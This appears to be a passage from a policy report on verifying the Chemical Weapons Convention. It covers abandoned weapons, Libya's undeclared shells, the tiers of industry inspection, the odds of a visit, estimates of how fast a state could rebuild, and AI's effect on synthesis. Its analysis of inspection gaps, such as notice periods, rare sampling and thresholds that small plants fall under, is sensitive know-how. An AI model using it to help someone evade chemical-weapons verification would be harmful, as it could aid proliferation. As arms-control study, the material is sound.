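Inspectors have a right of access to a converted plant for the first ten years after its conversion. In 2012 the Executive Council decided how verification should continue after that. Between October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors visited one converted plant in Russia and one in Iraq under this decision, according to the OPCW. These visits are meant to catch any return to banned work, but they depend on safe access. In 2023 the Secretariat cancelled four planned inspections at converted plants in Libya and Iraq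 because of the security situation. OPCW (2025) reported that it inspected two of the Libyan plants in 2024.

### Old and abandoned weapons

The July 2023 milestone covered the stockpiles but not the weapons that earlier wars had left in the ground, for which the convention has separate rules. Old chemical weapons are those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too decayed to use. Abandoned chemical weapons are those that a state left on another country's territory after 1 January 1925 without its consent.

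By the end of 2024, 19 states had declared 157,445 old chemical weapons and reported destroying about 78% of them. The number declared had grown by about 4,000 in a year because people keep finding more. Inspectors visited sites in Belgium, France, Germany and three other countries in 2024. These weapons could not form the basis of a modern arsenal, but they can still injure people who dig them up.

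The largest abandoned stock is in China, where the Japanese army left its chemical munitions at the end of the Second World War. Japan has to provide the money, experts and equipment for destroying them, and China has to cooperate. The two governments declare the items separately, so their figures can be checked against each other. At the end of 2024 their counts differed by only 12 items.

By 31 January 2026, the OPCW had verified that Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, or about 86%, but the number of declared items keeps rising as teams dig. At the end of August 2023, Japan had destroyed 78,092 of the 105,234 items then declared, according to the OPCW. Over the next 29 months it destroyed more than 71,000 items, yet the number awaiting destruction fell by only about 2,100, to just over 25,000. Japan and China worked faster than ever in those months, using four large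 detonation chambers at Haerbaling, in the north-east, and mobile plants elsewhere.

No one can give a reliable finishing date while the total is still growing. In March 2026, the OPCW's Director-General told members not to describe the period of destruction as over until all the abandoned weapons in China were gone.

Under the convention, governments need not declare or destroy chemical weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985, as long as these stay where they are. Tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical munitions lie in the Baltic Sea alone. The exemption is reasonable because recovering such weapons could be more dangerous than leaving them, and they are of little use to an army.

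### Libya's hidden shells

Inspectors can check a declaration thoroughly and still miss what the government left out. They count the munitions in declared bunkers, but they don't visit an undeclared bunker unless someone has a reason to ask about it.

Albania's omission seems to have been innocent. It joined the convention without declaring any weapons, and in 2002 officials came across several hundred containers of chemical agent in a bunker in the hills near Tirana. The country's communist rulers had acquired them decades earlier. Albania reported them in 2003 and destroyed them with American money.

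Libya's omission was deliberate. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in December 2003, and Libya joined the convention soon afterwards. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas in bulk containers, a much larger quantity of ingredients and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Bulldozers crushed the bombs within weeks while inspectors watched. Libya began destroying the mustard gas only in October 2010 and had destroyed about half when equipment failed in February 2011. The uprising against Gaddafi then began, and the inspectors had to stay away.

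After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more chemical weapons. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed that the old government had hidden several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas, along with a few filled aerial bombs. Libya added them to its declaration and destroyed them by early 2014. The last of Libya's chemical weapons ingredients went by sea to Germany in 2016 because of the danger that armed groups might seize them. A plant at Munster, which had also treated chemicals from Syria, finished destroying them the following year.

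Gaddafi gave up most of his chemical arsenal but kept the part his army could have used soonest. The hidden agent weighed only a tonne or two, a small fraction of the declared stock, but it was in shells that were ready to fire. The declared mustard gas was in containers, and the bombs that might have carried it had been scrapped by March 2004.

If Gaddafi had stayed in power and his engineers had repaired the equipment, Libya would have destroyed the rest of its declared mustard gas. The OPCW would then have correctly confirmed the destruction of every weapon Libya had declared, but Gaddafi would still have had the shells he had not declared. Confirming that a country has destroyed everything on its list does not show that the list is complete, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

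Heydenrych suggests that a list might be incomplete because some stocks may not have been found, some governments may be hiding weapons, and armed groups may have taken others before anyone could declare them. The first two possibilities are a concern because, of the eight states that have declared stockpiles, at least three (Albania, Libya and Syria) left weapons out of their first declarations.

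Russia's declaration is also disputed, and the United States has long maintained that it was incomplete. The novichok attack in Salisbury came less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW's final list of chemicals that possessor states declared does not name any novichok.

Inspectors can check a declaration against production records, purchases of ingredients and samples from old plants, and ask the government to explain any gaps. Üzümcü proposed in the EuChemS speech that states joining in future with chemical weapons might serve a probationary period before becoming full members. This could expose a government that obstructs inspectors, as Syria's did. It would probably not have caught Gaddafi's government, which cooperated for years in destroying its declared weapons while hiding others.

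Libya's shells were discovered because a new government reported them, and Albania's containers because officials looked in a bunker. After such a discovery, someone has to secure the site, identify the contents and pay to destroy them, often in a poor or unstable country. Koblentz (*Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026) reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and warned that this put critical work at risk.

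## Inspecting the chemical industry

Since the declared stockpiles were destroyed, the OPCW has mostly inspected civilian factories. Its annual report says that 200 of its 229 inspections in 2024 were at industrial sites. At a dye works or a pesticide plant, inspectors look for signs that someone is misusing a lawful business, and they usually expect to find none.

Members have declared about 5,500 such sites, and the OPCW visits about 200 a year. Whether such thin coverage can deter a government from cheating depends on what inspectors can see at a plant and how much that government would lose if caught.

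### Four tiers of plant

The convention sorts plants into four tiers. Three of them follow the schedules, and the fourth covers plants whose products are on no schedule.

Schedule 1 chemicals have the strictest rules. *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, limits each member to one tonne of them at any time. A member may hold them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and normally has to make them at a single small facility that its government has approved.

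Part VII, the *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, covers sites that make, process or consume these chemicals, since a customer could divert a chemical as easily as its manufacturer could. Part VIII, the *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, covers only sites that make them, so a company that buys phosgene and turns it into plastic does not have to declare its plant under Part VIII. Companies sell Schedule 3 chemicals in such bulk that tracking every customer would take far more inspectors than the OPCW has.

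The fourth tier, by far the largest, covers "other chemical production facilities", which make large quantities of organic chemicals outside the schedules. Their present products may be harmless, but the facilities matter because their equipment and staff might be able to switch to making dangerous ones. Part IX, the *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, sets a lower declaration threshold for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. It exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

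| Tier | Sites a member must declare | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production facilities, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | All declared facilities | 24 hours | None |
| Schedule 2 | Those making, processing or using more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Those above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
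| Schedule 3 | Those making more than 30 tonnes of a chemical | Those making more than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other production facilities | Those making more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Those making more than 200 tonnes, on either measure | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The thresholds are yearly amounts. For Schedule 2 they apply to any of the previous three years as well as to the year ahead, so a company cannot leave the system by pausing production for a few months.

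Companies also report less in the lower tiers. A Schedule 2 site declares how much of each chemical it made, used, imported and sold, and for what purpose. A Schedule 3 site gives its output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. A site in the fourth tier gives its name, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and a range for its total output. It does not have to list its individual products, so inspectors may arrive knowing very little about it.

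### From notice to final report

Suppose the OPCW selects a fourth-tier British factory that makes an ingredient for dyes. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for companies, the OPCW notifies the British national authority at least five days before the visit, and the authority telephones the company at once.

Two to four inspectors fly to one of six designated airports, where British officials check their passports, their equipment and the mandate the Director-General has signed. The inspectors must reach the factory within 12 hours of landing. Two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down stay with them during the visit to help the company and to keep the inspectors within their mandate.

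The inspection begins with a manager's briefing of up to three hours on the site's history, layout and products. The inspectors then agree a plan with their hosts and walk through the site. They concentrate on the plants that make the declared chemicals, but they usually also ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, disused buildings and the first-aid room. Unusual safety equipment might suggest that the staff handle something more toxic than the site has declared. The inspectors may watch employees operate machinery but may not operate it themselves.

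After the walk-through, inspectors compare the declaration with the company's own records, such as production logs, invoices and delivery notes. At sites that handle scheduled chemicals, they use these to calculate a mass balance. Suppose a site began the year with 20 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical and made another 100. It turned 70 tonnes into other products and sold 35, so 15 tonnes should remain. If the tanks hold only 5 tonnes, the company has to explain the missing 10.

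The check at the dye factory is weaker, because inspectors mainly confirm that the previous year's total output fits the declared range. At a Schedule 2 site, the company must provide the relevant records, and inspectors normally go back three years. At sites in the two lower tiers, inspectors may see records only if they and the government agree that the records would help. They also need agreement to enter parts of the site away from the declared plants.

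Inspectors can test for scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. Employees take the samples while inspectors watch, and the analysis normally takes place on site. Samples can go to an outside laboratory only with the government's agreement. The convention's text calls for sampling at Schedule 2 sites and makes it optional in the two tiers below. Sampling is rare in all tiers. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included it, and no industry inspections did in 2021 or 2022, so most visits rely on what inspectors can see and read.

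Some of what inspectors see would be valuable to a rival company, so the convention gives the host a right to "managed access". Staff may cover a sensitive machine, log off computers unrelated to the inspection, or clear papers from an office. They may also let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The company must still show in some other way that it is complying, and the British guide warns that routine use of these measures would arouse suspicion.

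Before the inspectors leave, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent. The company can also decide how confidential the report should be. Unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the implementing law is a crime in Britain, apart from a few defined exceptions.

The team writes its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, and the company and its escorts can suggest corrections. A final report usually follows within two weeks. For the mildest finding, the team requests further information, often about something as small as a wrong address. An "issue requiring further attention" is a more serious error, such as omitting a plant that should have been declared. Inspectors record an "uncertainty" when missing records or blocked access prevent them from confirming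 that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals or diverting other chemicals. An uncertainty is rare, and it suggests to every other member that the country may be breaking the convention.

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties in 2024. Eleven inspections raised issues requiring further attention, and 108 ended with a request for more information in declarations. Because of errors in declarations, three teams went to factories that did not qualify for inspection. More than half of the inspections found something to correct, mostly faults in paperwork.

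### Why the industry accepted inspectors

Chemical manufacturers helped shape the inspection system, even though no company likes having foreign officials in its control room. Australia brought them together with governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and the American manufacturers' association later urged the Senate to ratify the convention. The British government consulted its chemical industry intensively before the convention took effect.

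Manufacturers took part in the talks partly because they knew where inspections would cause them problems. Many of the final rules suit them well. No site in the lower three tiers can receive more than two routine inspections a year, and most visits last no more than a day. Companies in the two lowest tiers report ranges instead of exact output, and managed access protects their processes. Without the industry's involvement, diplomats who had never run a factory might have written harsher rules.

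Trade rules gave companies another reason to support the convention. Since 2000, members have been allowed to buy and sell Schedule 2 chemicals only among themselves. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members require a certificate with the user's name and a commitment to lawful use. A manufacturer whose government stayed out of the convention would therefore lose customers, while one whose government joined would face much the same rules as its foreign competitors. For 2023, members declared transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

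Companies also had their reputations to consider. Foreign suppliers had provided some of the raw materials for Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, and an honest manufacturer benefits from a system that can show it isn't helping to make weapons. A one-day visit every few decades is also a small burden compared with the export ban that Burton proposed in 1925.

The low burden is also the system's main weakness, because the rules that make inspections tolerable also help companies that cheat. Five days' notice gives a factory time to find the right staff and papers, but also gives a cheat time to stop production and clean up. A government that wanted longer visits, shorter notice and more sampling would have to ask companies to give up some of the protections that won their support.

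### How many sites inspectors reach

The table shows the number of sites at the end of 2024, the latest published count, and the inspections in 2025, which the OPCW reported to its Executive Council in March 2026.

| Tier | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2025 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 21% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
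| Other production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

At these rates, inspectors would take between two and three years to visit every Schedule 1 facility, nearly five years to visit every Schedule 2 site, and 34 years to visit every site in the fourth tier. The OPCW deliberately gives most attention to the most dangerous chemicals, but this leaves 95% of inspectable sites in tiers where visits are rare.

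The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries, about half of the 80 that had sites open to inspection. The Secretariat saves money by having teams inspect more than one site on some trips. It made 54 such trips in 2024, and 12 of them included sites in more than one country.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections in every year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2026 it planned 210 for that year and 241 for 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the return to the old level and asked members to provide adequate resources for it. But the Director-General warned in March that the plan for 2026 might not be feasible if travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries persisted.

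### A site's chance of a visit

The convention also limits how many Schedule 3 and other-facility inspections a country can receive each year. The limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites in those two tiers, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites, and further growth in its industry does not raise the limit.

A country with 100 sites can therefore receive up to eight of these inspections a year. A country with 1,000 sites would be due 53 under the first half of the rule, but the limit reduces this to 20. If the OPCW uses its full allowance, every site is open to inspection, and a computer draws the sites at random each year, then a given site has an 8% chance of an annual visit in the first country and 2% in the second.

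A plant's chance of going ten years without a visit is 0.92^10, or 43%, in the smaller country and 0.98^10, or 82%, in the larger one. The chance of at least one visit is therefore about 57% in the smaller country and 18% in the larger one. The rule gives the least coverage to the countries with the most plants, which are also likely to have the most latent capacity.

The OPCW's software selects sites partly at random, but it also considers geographical balance and what is known about each plant, and it selects a site less often once inspectors have been there. If it never selected the same site twice, the chance of a site being inspected within ten years would rise to 80% in the smaller country and 20% in the larger one. The increase would be substantial in the smaller country but slight in the larger one, where 20 visits a year can cover only 200 sites in a decade.

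In most countries, the OPCW's budget limits inspections more than the treaty does. In 2025 the OPCW made 140 visits to the two lowest tiers, which had 4,815 inspectable sites. At that rate, the average site has about a 2.9% chance of being inspected in a year and a 26% chance over ten years. A country with 100 sites would receive about three visits a year, while the convention allows eight.

Countries with large chemical industries do reach the limit. Yearly figures from India's national authority, the NACWC, show exactly 20 inspections in these two tiers in both 2014 and 2017, and never more than 20 in any year from 2002 to 2023. A bigger budget alone would not have allowed more of these inspections in India in 2014 or 2017.

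Inspectors also have to notice the misuse when they visit. If they did so half the time, to take an illustrative figure, the yearly chance of detection at a misused site would fall to 4% in the smaller country and 1% in the larger one. Over ten years, the chance would rise to 34% and 10%, but a government that needed the plant for only one year would face just the 4% or 1%. Routine inspection is therefore much better at catching a long-running programme than a short one.

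Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often inspectors would notice misuse, and the rate probably varies a great deal. It would be hard for an operator to hide a change of product from experienced chemists who arrived while the plant was running, but easier if the operator had five days' warning and the inspectors took no samples.

### What routine inspections miss

These chances apply only to declared sites, so inspectors make no routine visits to a plant that its government has left off the list. They could reach it through a challenge inspection, but no member had requested one by October 2025.

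Some omissions are innocent, since a company may not know that a product counts or may have passed the threshold for the first time. Declarations are also often late. The OPCW reports that 68 of the 88 members with facilities or activities to declare for 2023 sent their declarations on time. The record for Schedule 1 is slightly better. The OPCW (2025) reports that 21 of the 24 states with such facilities met the October 2025 deadline for declaring their 2026 plans.

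The exporter and the importer both report the same shipment, so comparing their figures should help expose missing declarations. But in the declarations for 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers large enough for both sides to declare (70%) did not match. Many of the mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as a cargo that left port in December and arrived in January, but having so many would make a real diversion hard to spot.

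The thresholds create another gap because they are set in tonnes, which made sense when the main worry was an arsenal for a large war. A small plant that makes strong medicines for a specialised market may have modern equipment and skilled chemists but never produce enough to reach the fourth tier. At the end of 2024, 176 sites in the fourth tier were large enough to be declared but too small to be inspected.

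This gap is growing as production methods improve. The OPCW's Director-General told members in November 2025 that new technology has made synthetic opioids such as fentanyl faster, easier and cheaper to produce. Members have also been discussing how to treat processes that use living organisms or enzymes, and factories that make highly potent drugs. Lower thresholds would add more of these plants to the list of sites open to inspection, but without more money, inspectors would be less likely to visit any given site already on it.

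Riot control agents are another gap, since they are outside the four tiers and get no regular inspections. At the end of 2024, 137 members had declared that they held these agents.

### National laws and late payments

The OPCW depends on governments to find the plants and make their owners cooperate. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, for example, obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to report what they do and to let OPCW inspectors in. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use the most dangerous chemicals needs a licence. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year for information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). A company that fails to keep adequate records or blocks an inspection can face prosecution.

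In a country without such a law, officials may have no right to demand figures from a factory and no way to penalize an owner who ignores them. If that country then declares that it has no relevant plants, the declaration is weak evidence, because factory owners were not required to report. The 62 members with partial laws or none are therefore a weakness in the system, even if many of them have very little chemical industry.

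Only the Marshall Islands, the Philippines and Samoa completed their legislation between the Conferences of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the remaining 62 countries would need about two decades. Legislation is also incomplete in much of the Middle East, where Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a paper for a UN conference on a regional weapons-free zone, lists comprehensive laws in 14 of the 24 states concerned. Five had partial laws and five had none, including two that have not joined the convention.

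Late payments are a more immediate problem. Members owe their contributions at the start of the year, and most do not pay on time. In October 2025, delays by several governments, including some of the largest contributors, forced the Secretariat to use up its reserve fund. Even when full, this fund covers only about five weeks of work. Payments at the end of that month kept the organisation running until the new year.

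An inspectorate that might run out of money in the autumn cannot easily hire more inspectors or commit to more visits. Members have also asked it to help find and destroy what remains of Syria's programme, but left most of the cost to voluntary donations. By paying late, a government could weaken inspections without openly attacking them. Most late payers probably have more ordinary reasons, but their delays leave the inspectorate just as short of money.

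### Whether a small risk is enough

An inspection system doesn't have to catch every cheat. According to the British guide, inspections are meant to build confidence among members and deter anyone who might break the rules. A government will be deterred if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating.

A government with a 10% chance of being caught, as in the larger country above, should expect to lose by cheating if the harm from discovery would be more than ten times the benefit of the weapons. With a 34% chance, the harm would have to be only about three times the benefit. Sanctions, the loss of allies and the risk of an attack could easily do that much harm to a country that gains little from chemical weapons. But a government may find the same risk acceptable if it thinks its survival is at stake, or expects powerful friends to protect it from punishment.

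The risk of detection also grows with the size of the programme. If a government in the larger country misused five declared plants for ten years, each with a 1% chance of detection a year, inspectors would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the draws are independent, and it leaves out employees who might talk. A government that wanted a large arsenal from its civilian plants would therefore run a much higher risk of being caught than one that wanted a few hundred litres.

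The possibility of inspection can make cheating harder even at factories that are never inspected. The managers of a misused factory would have to keep false records that matched their purchases, sales and waste, and have them ready for a visit at five days' notice. A careful government might build a secret plant instead, but it would then lose the cover of an ordinary business. It would also need new buildings, equipment and staff, which would cost money and might attract the attention of foreign intelligence services.

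This is a good argument for routine inspections, and it explains why even a 3% yearly chance of a visit is worth paying for. But if inspections work as intended, a determined cheat will use a secret plant instead of one that inspectors visit, and someone other than the inspectors will have to find it.

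## Estimating how fast a state could rebuild

A government that makes a banned agent in a secret plant still has work to do before its army can use the agent. How long that takes matters more now that member states have destroyed the last declared weapons.

### From a chemical industry to an arsenal

After a state makes a chemical agent, its army still has to keep the agent from degrading in storage, load it into munitions and get those to a target. It also has to protect and train its soldiers and give its commanders a doctrine, meaning agreed rules on when to use gas and for what purpose.

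| Stage | What a country may already have | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Making the agent | Chemists, engineers, adaptable plants and many ingredients | Traces in samples from the site, unusual purchases, signs of exposure in workers |
| Stabilising and storing it | Ordinary chemical storage, but little experience with war gases | Guarded depots, which look much like other ammunition stores |
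| Filling munitions | Factories for conventional shells and bombs | Tests of munitions |
| Delivering them | Artillery, aircraft and missiles | Missile launches, but changes to aircraft are harder to see |
| Protecting troops | Masks and suits, which the convention allows | Large purchases, which may be purely defensive |
| Training and doctrine | Very little, unless the army has used gas before | Exercises, manuals, the testimony of defectors |

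Civilian industry supplies much of the first stage but little of the later ones. Most countries with a modern army already have the guns and aircraft, and many make their own shells. Outsiders can see more of the military stages, but these may come late in the programme.

Some stages can overlap, since engineers can prepare shells while chemists convert a plant. A government can also skip some stages if it has modest requirements for the weapon. Agent for immediate use does not have to last for years in storage, and an air force attacking villagers who have no masks needs much less preparation than an army facing well-equipped troops. Any estimate of rebuilding time therefore depends on what the government wants to do with the weapons.

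### Estimates from 1993 and from Iraq

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, estimated that a multipurpose plant capable of making certain pesticides or flame retardants could switch to nerve agents within weeks or months. That is longer than Zanetti's "almost overnight", but much shorter than the years diplomats may spend arguing about a violation.

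The estimate applies only to suitable plants. Commercial pesticide plants generally lacked the ingredients, equipment and safety procedures for nerve agents, and the office described conversion as "feasible but not trivial". It also warned that a state that had made an agent would still be several steps from a usable weapon. The office thought an arsenal of hundreds of tons would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, which most governments could afford.

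The office was less hopeful about detection. Nerve agent in a sample from a factory would be clear evidence, because it has almost no civilian use, but someone has to enter the factory to take the sample. In 1993 no highly reliable technology could detect production from outside the site. Corrosion-resistant pipes and powerful ventilation might arouse suspicion, but a government that cared little about its workers could do without them. The office therefore recommended combining declarations, inspections and other information, so that a cheating state would have to defeat all of them at once.

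A later estimate comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which had much better access. The United States and its allies sent it to look for banned weapons after invading Iraq in 2003. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. But it thought that by 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Nerve agent would have taken up to two years, and only if Iraq had imported ingredients it lacked. The nerve agent estimate is weaker evidence because it came from a single former Iraqi expert.

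Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in October 2004 how Iraq had reached this position (published as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence*, 2005). Iraq had shortened the time it needed partly as a by-product of building up its civilian chemical industry. Duelfer had found no explicit order from Saddam Hussein to do this for weapons purposes. The work needed hundreds of scientists, with the top expertise concentrated in a few dozen people.

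These figures cover only making the agent. Iraq had an advantage in the later stages, because it had used gas against Iran for years and could make several kinds of shell and bomb that it had previously filled with agent. It also built chemical and biological warheads for its missiles within months in 1990 and 1991. A country without that history would probably need longer for those stages, though one with a healthier chemical industry might make the agent sooner. Neither the American study of 1993 nor the Iraqi estimate gives a time for the whole process, from a civilian factory to a trained army with a usable stock.

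Iraq also shows how badly outsiders can misread the signs. Before the war, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had restarted production and might have up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later investigated 11 major depots suspected of links to these weapons and found plausible innocent explanations for the activity that had caused alarm. The depot with the strongest suspected link had not been involved. After a mistake like that, governments may wait for better proof before acting on the next warning, which would leave them less time to respond.

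### How far destruction can be irreversible

The convention requires possessors to destroy chemical agents in an "essentially irreversible" way. The negotiators probably included "essentially" because a chemist might sometimes recover a basic ingredient from the waste, although starting afresh would be easier (Walker 2024, *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*). Similarly, a foundry could recast the scrap from an old shell into a new one. A government gains almost nothing by trying to reverse the destruction, but it can still make new weapons.

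Walker's article uses a broader working definition, under which disarmament is irreversible to the extent that it limits a state's capacity to rearm. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, and the time needed to rebuild is a reasonable measure of it. Demolishing a specialised plant and losing the people who ran it to retirement both add to that time.

How much skill a country loses depends on its civilian industry. Duelfer told the senators that Iraq's nuclear weapons team decayed steadily after 1991, even though Saddam tried to keep it together. A nuclear programme needed thousands of scientists and a large physical plant, and the time Iraq would have needed to build a bomb tended to grow. Over the same period, the time it would have needed to make chemical agents fell, because ordinary factories gave chemists and engineers relevant work.

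Verification also tends to weaken over time. Russia objected to any further checks on converted weapons plants after their first ten years, and Walker describes a compromise of at least one more inspection and five years of monitoring. Latent capacity in the wider chemical industry remains after such checks end.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, recruited trained chemists and built a plant meant to make sarin by the tonne. The plant never worked as intended, but the sect made smaller amounts elsewhere. The sect killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The Tokyo attack injured thousands more.

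The sect had a lethal agent but no military capability. The sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and its means of spreading the agent were crude. The sect had no stock of reliable munitions and no force trained to fight with them. It had used its money and chemists to get through part of the first stage, but it had little to draw on for the others.

This is only limited reassurance about states, because a government could give the same chemists an arms industry, a test range and protection from the police. The weapon also did terrible harm to commuters, even though it would have been nearly useless against soldiers with masks.

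The police had evidence early enough to prevent the subway attack but did not act on it in time. On 1 January 1995 a Japanese newspaper reported that they had found chemical residues linked to sarin near the sect's compound. They raided the compound on 22 March, two days after the attack.

### The breakout condition

A ban is exposed to breakout when two things are true:

- rebuilding takes less time than detection plus response;
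- being first brings a gain worth the risk.

The first part is true when the warning time is shorter than the time other governments need to respond. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison. All times are in months and are counted from the start of the secret programme, except the response time, which is counted from the programme's detection.

| Case | Rebuild | Detect | Respond | Result |
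|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small secret stock | 2 | 12 | 3 | Response comes 13 months too late |
| Militarily significant arsenal | 18 | 9 | 6 | Response comes 3 months early |
| The same arsenal, built faster | 12 | 9 | 6 | Response comes 3 months too late |

A state could make a small stock well before inspectors were likely to detect it. No plausible improvement in factory inspections would change that, so prevention depends on deterring the state with the risk of exposure. If the harm to a government from exposure would be 20 times the benefit it expects from the stock, a 10% chance of exposure should deter it, but a 2% chance would not. For small stocks, identifying a poisoner after an attack therefore matters more than finding the laboratory beforehand.

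The larger arsenal passes the time test by a much smaller margin. If the programme takes 18 months, other governments have nine months of warning and need only six. If it takes 12 months and detection still takes nine, they have only three months of warning. Slower detection could also leave them too little time. If inspectors and intelligence services needed 14 months to notice the 18-month programme, only four months of warning would remain.

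How long a response takes depends on what it has to achieve. Sanctions might take a year to hurt, while a neighbour could perhaps issue masks to its troops in two months. If the masks removed most of the military advantage of chemical weapons, three months of warning would be enough. A ban can therefore survive a short warning time if the victim has a quick defence, because a violator would not gain much by being first.

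If both sides can rebuild, the first to do so gains only a temporary lead. A lead of a few weeks might decide a short war but would matter little in a long one. The breakout condition applies to any ban on something people could make again, including a possible ban on some kinds of frontier AI.

### Whether technology is shortening the time

The 1993 American estimate of weeks or months already assumed a flexible plant. A newer concern is that a violator may need less equipment and less skill. In April 2025 Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, warned the organisation's working group on AI that advances in synthesis might lower the barriers to making chemical agents and allow production below the amounts that members have to declare (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The Secretariat had begun to explore choosing inspections more by risk, but members did not agree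 on how to define risk.

The group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes what used to hold back people who wanted to make these agents. They needed ingredients, special equipment, suppliers and tacit knowledge, which is the practical skill chemists gain over years of solving problems. AI tools can now help plan how to make a molecule, which reduces the time and expertise that planning requires. Some suppliers offer such tools with little or no check on who is using them.

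Automated laboratories could also change the practical work. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet. A study by the RAND research institute had found 15 organisations offering this. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. The group noted that someone could, in principle, combine these services to design and make a complex molecule without handling any chemicals. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases of ingredients and equipment might then see only part of the activity.

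The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons dates from 2022, when Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known warfare agents. This was an early demonstration, and the specialised model it used is now several years old.

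But the predicted toxicity may be wrong, and the proposed molecule may be impractical to make or may break down in storage. Even if it is as deadly as predicted, someone has to make enough of it, put it in a munition and deliver it. A government that wants an arsenal also has little need for a new poison when the old ones work. The main attraction of a new one is that inspectors might not recognise it. The OPCW group warned that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may fall outside current controls, although any of them would be illegal as a weapon under the general purpose criterion.

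AI and automated laboratories therefore seem most useful for making a small secret stock, which already fails the time test. Planning a synthesis is a small part of building an arsenal, and better software and robotic research laboratories do not replace the factories, shell filling and military training that an arsenal also requires.

A stronger reason to worry about the larger arsenal is that a lack of practical skill has held back real programmes. Aum's plant failed despite its trained chemists, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that even Iraq's state programme had made poor-quality sarin. If AI can supply some of the experience these teams lacked, a country with no veterans of a weapons programme might rebuild almost as fast as one that had them. In the invented example, saving a little over three months would be enough to leave the ban vulnerable. The OPCW group's chapter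 on synthesis and automation does not estimate the time saved.

AI could also help inspectors notice a violation sooner. The group recommended using software to digitise members' declarations and look for inconsistencies, with people checking the results. This could be useful because so many export and import figures do not match. The group also suggested using AI to search for ways of making known agents from ingredients that are not on any schedule, so that the OPCW could find the gaps in its monitoring before a violator did.

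Some of the new evidence, however, would be in the records of private companies. The group counts unusual queries to chemistry software and anonymous access for sensitive work among the possible signs of misuse, and factory inspectors would not normally see either. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so the group proposed that it keep a list of suppliers, warn them about the risks and encourage them to check their customers.

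These findings may soon be out of date. AI models have improved a great deal since the group finished its work in December 2025, and the group concluded that no single assessment would be enough. According to the OPCW, the group's report was public in March 2026, but the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt it and the Director-General had to endorse it. The group also wanted the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers, who would compete for money with the inspectors the Secretariat already struggles to afford.

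## Investigating a suspected violation and deciding what follows

An early warning helps only if a government acts on it, because the Technical Secretariat can monitor allegations but has no authority to open a case itself. The Director-General reminded the Executive Council of this again in March 2026. A member state has to request a case, using one of four procedures.

| Procedure | Who may start it | How fast it moves | Who can stop it | What it can establish |
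|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any member | The accused state has 10 days to answer | Nobody, but the accused state writes the answer | That state's explanation |
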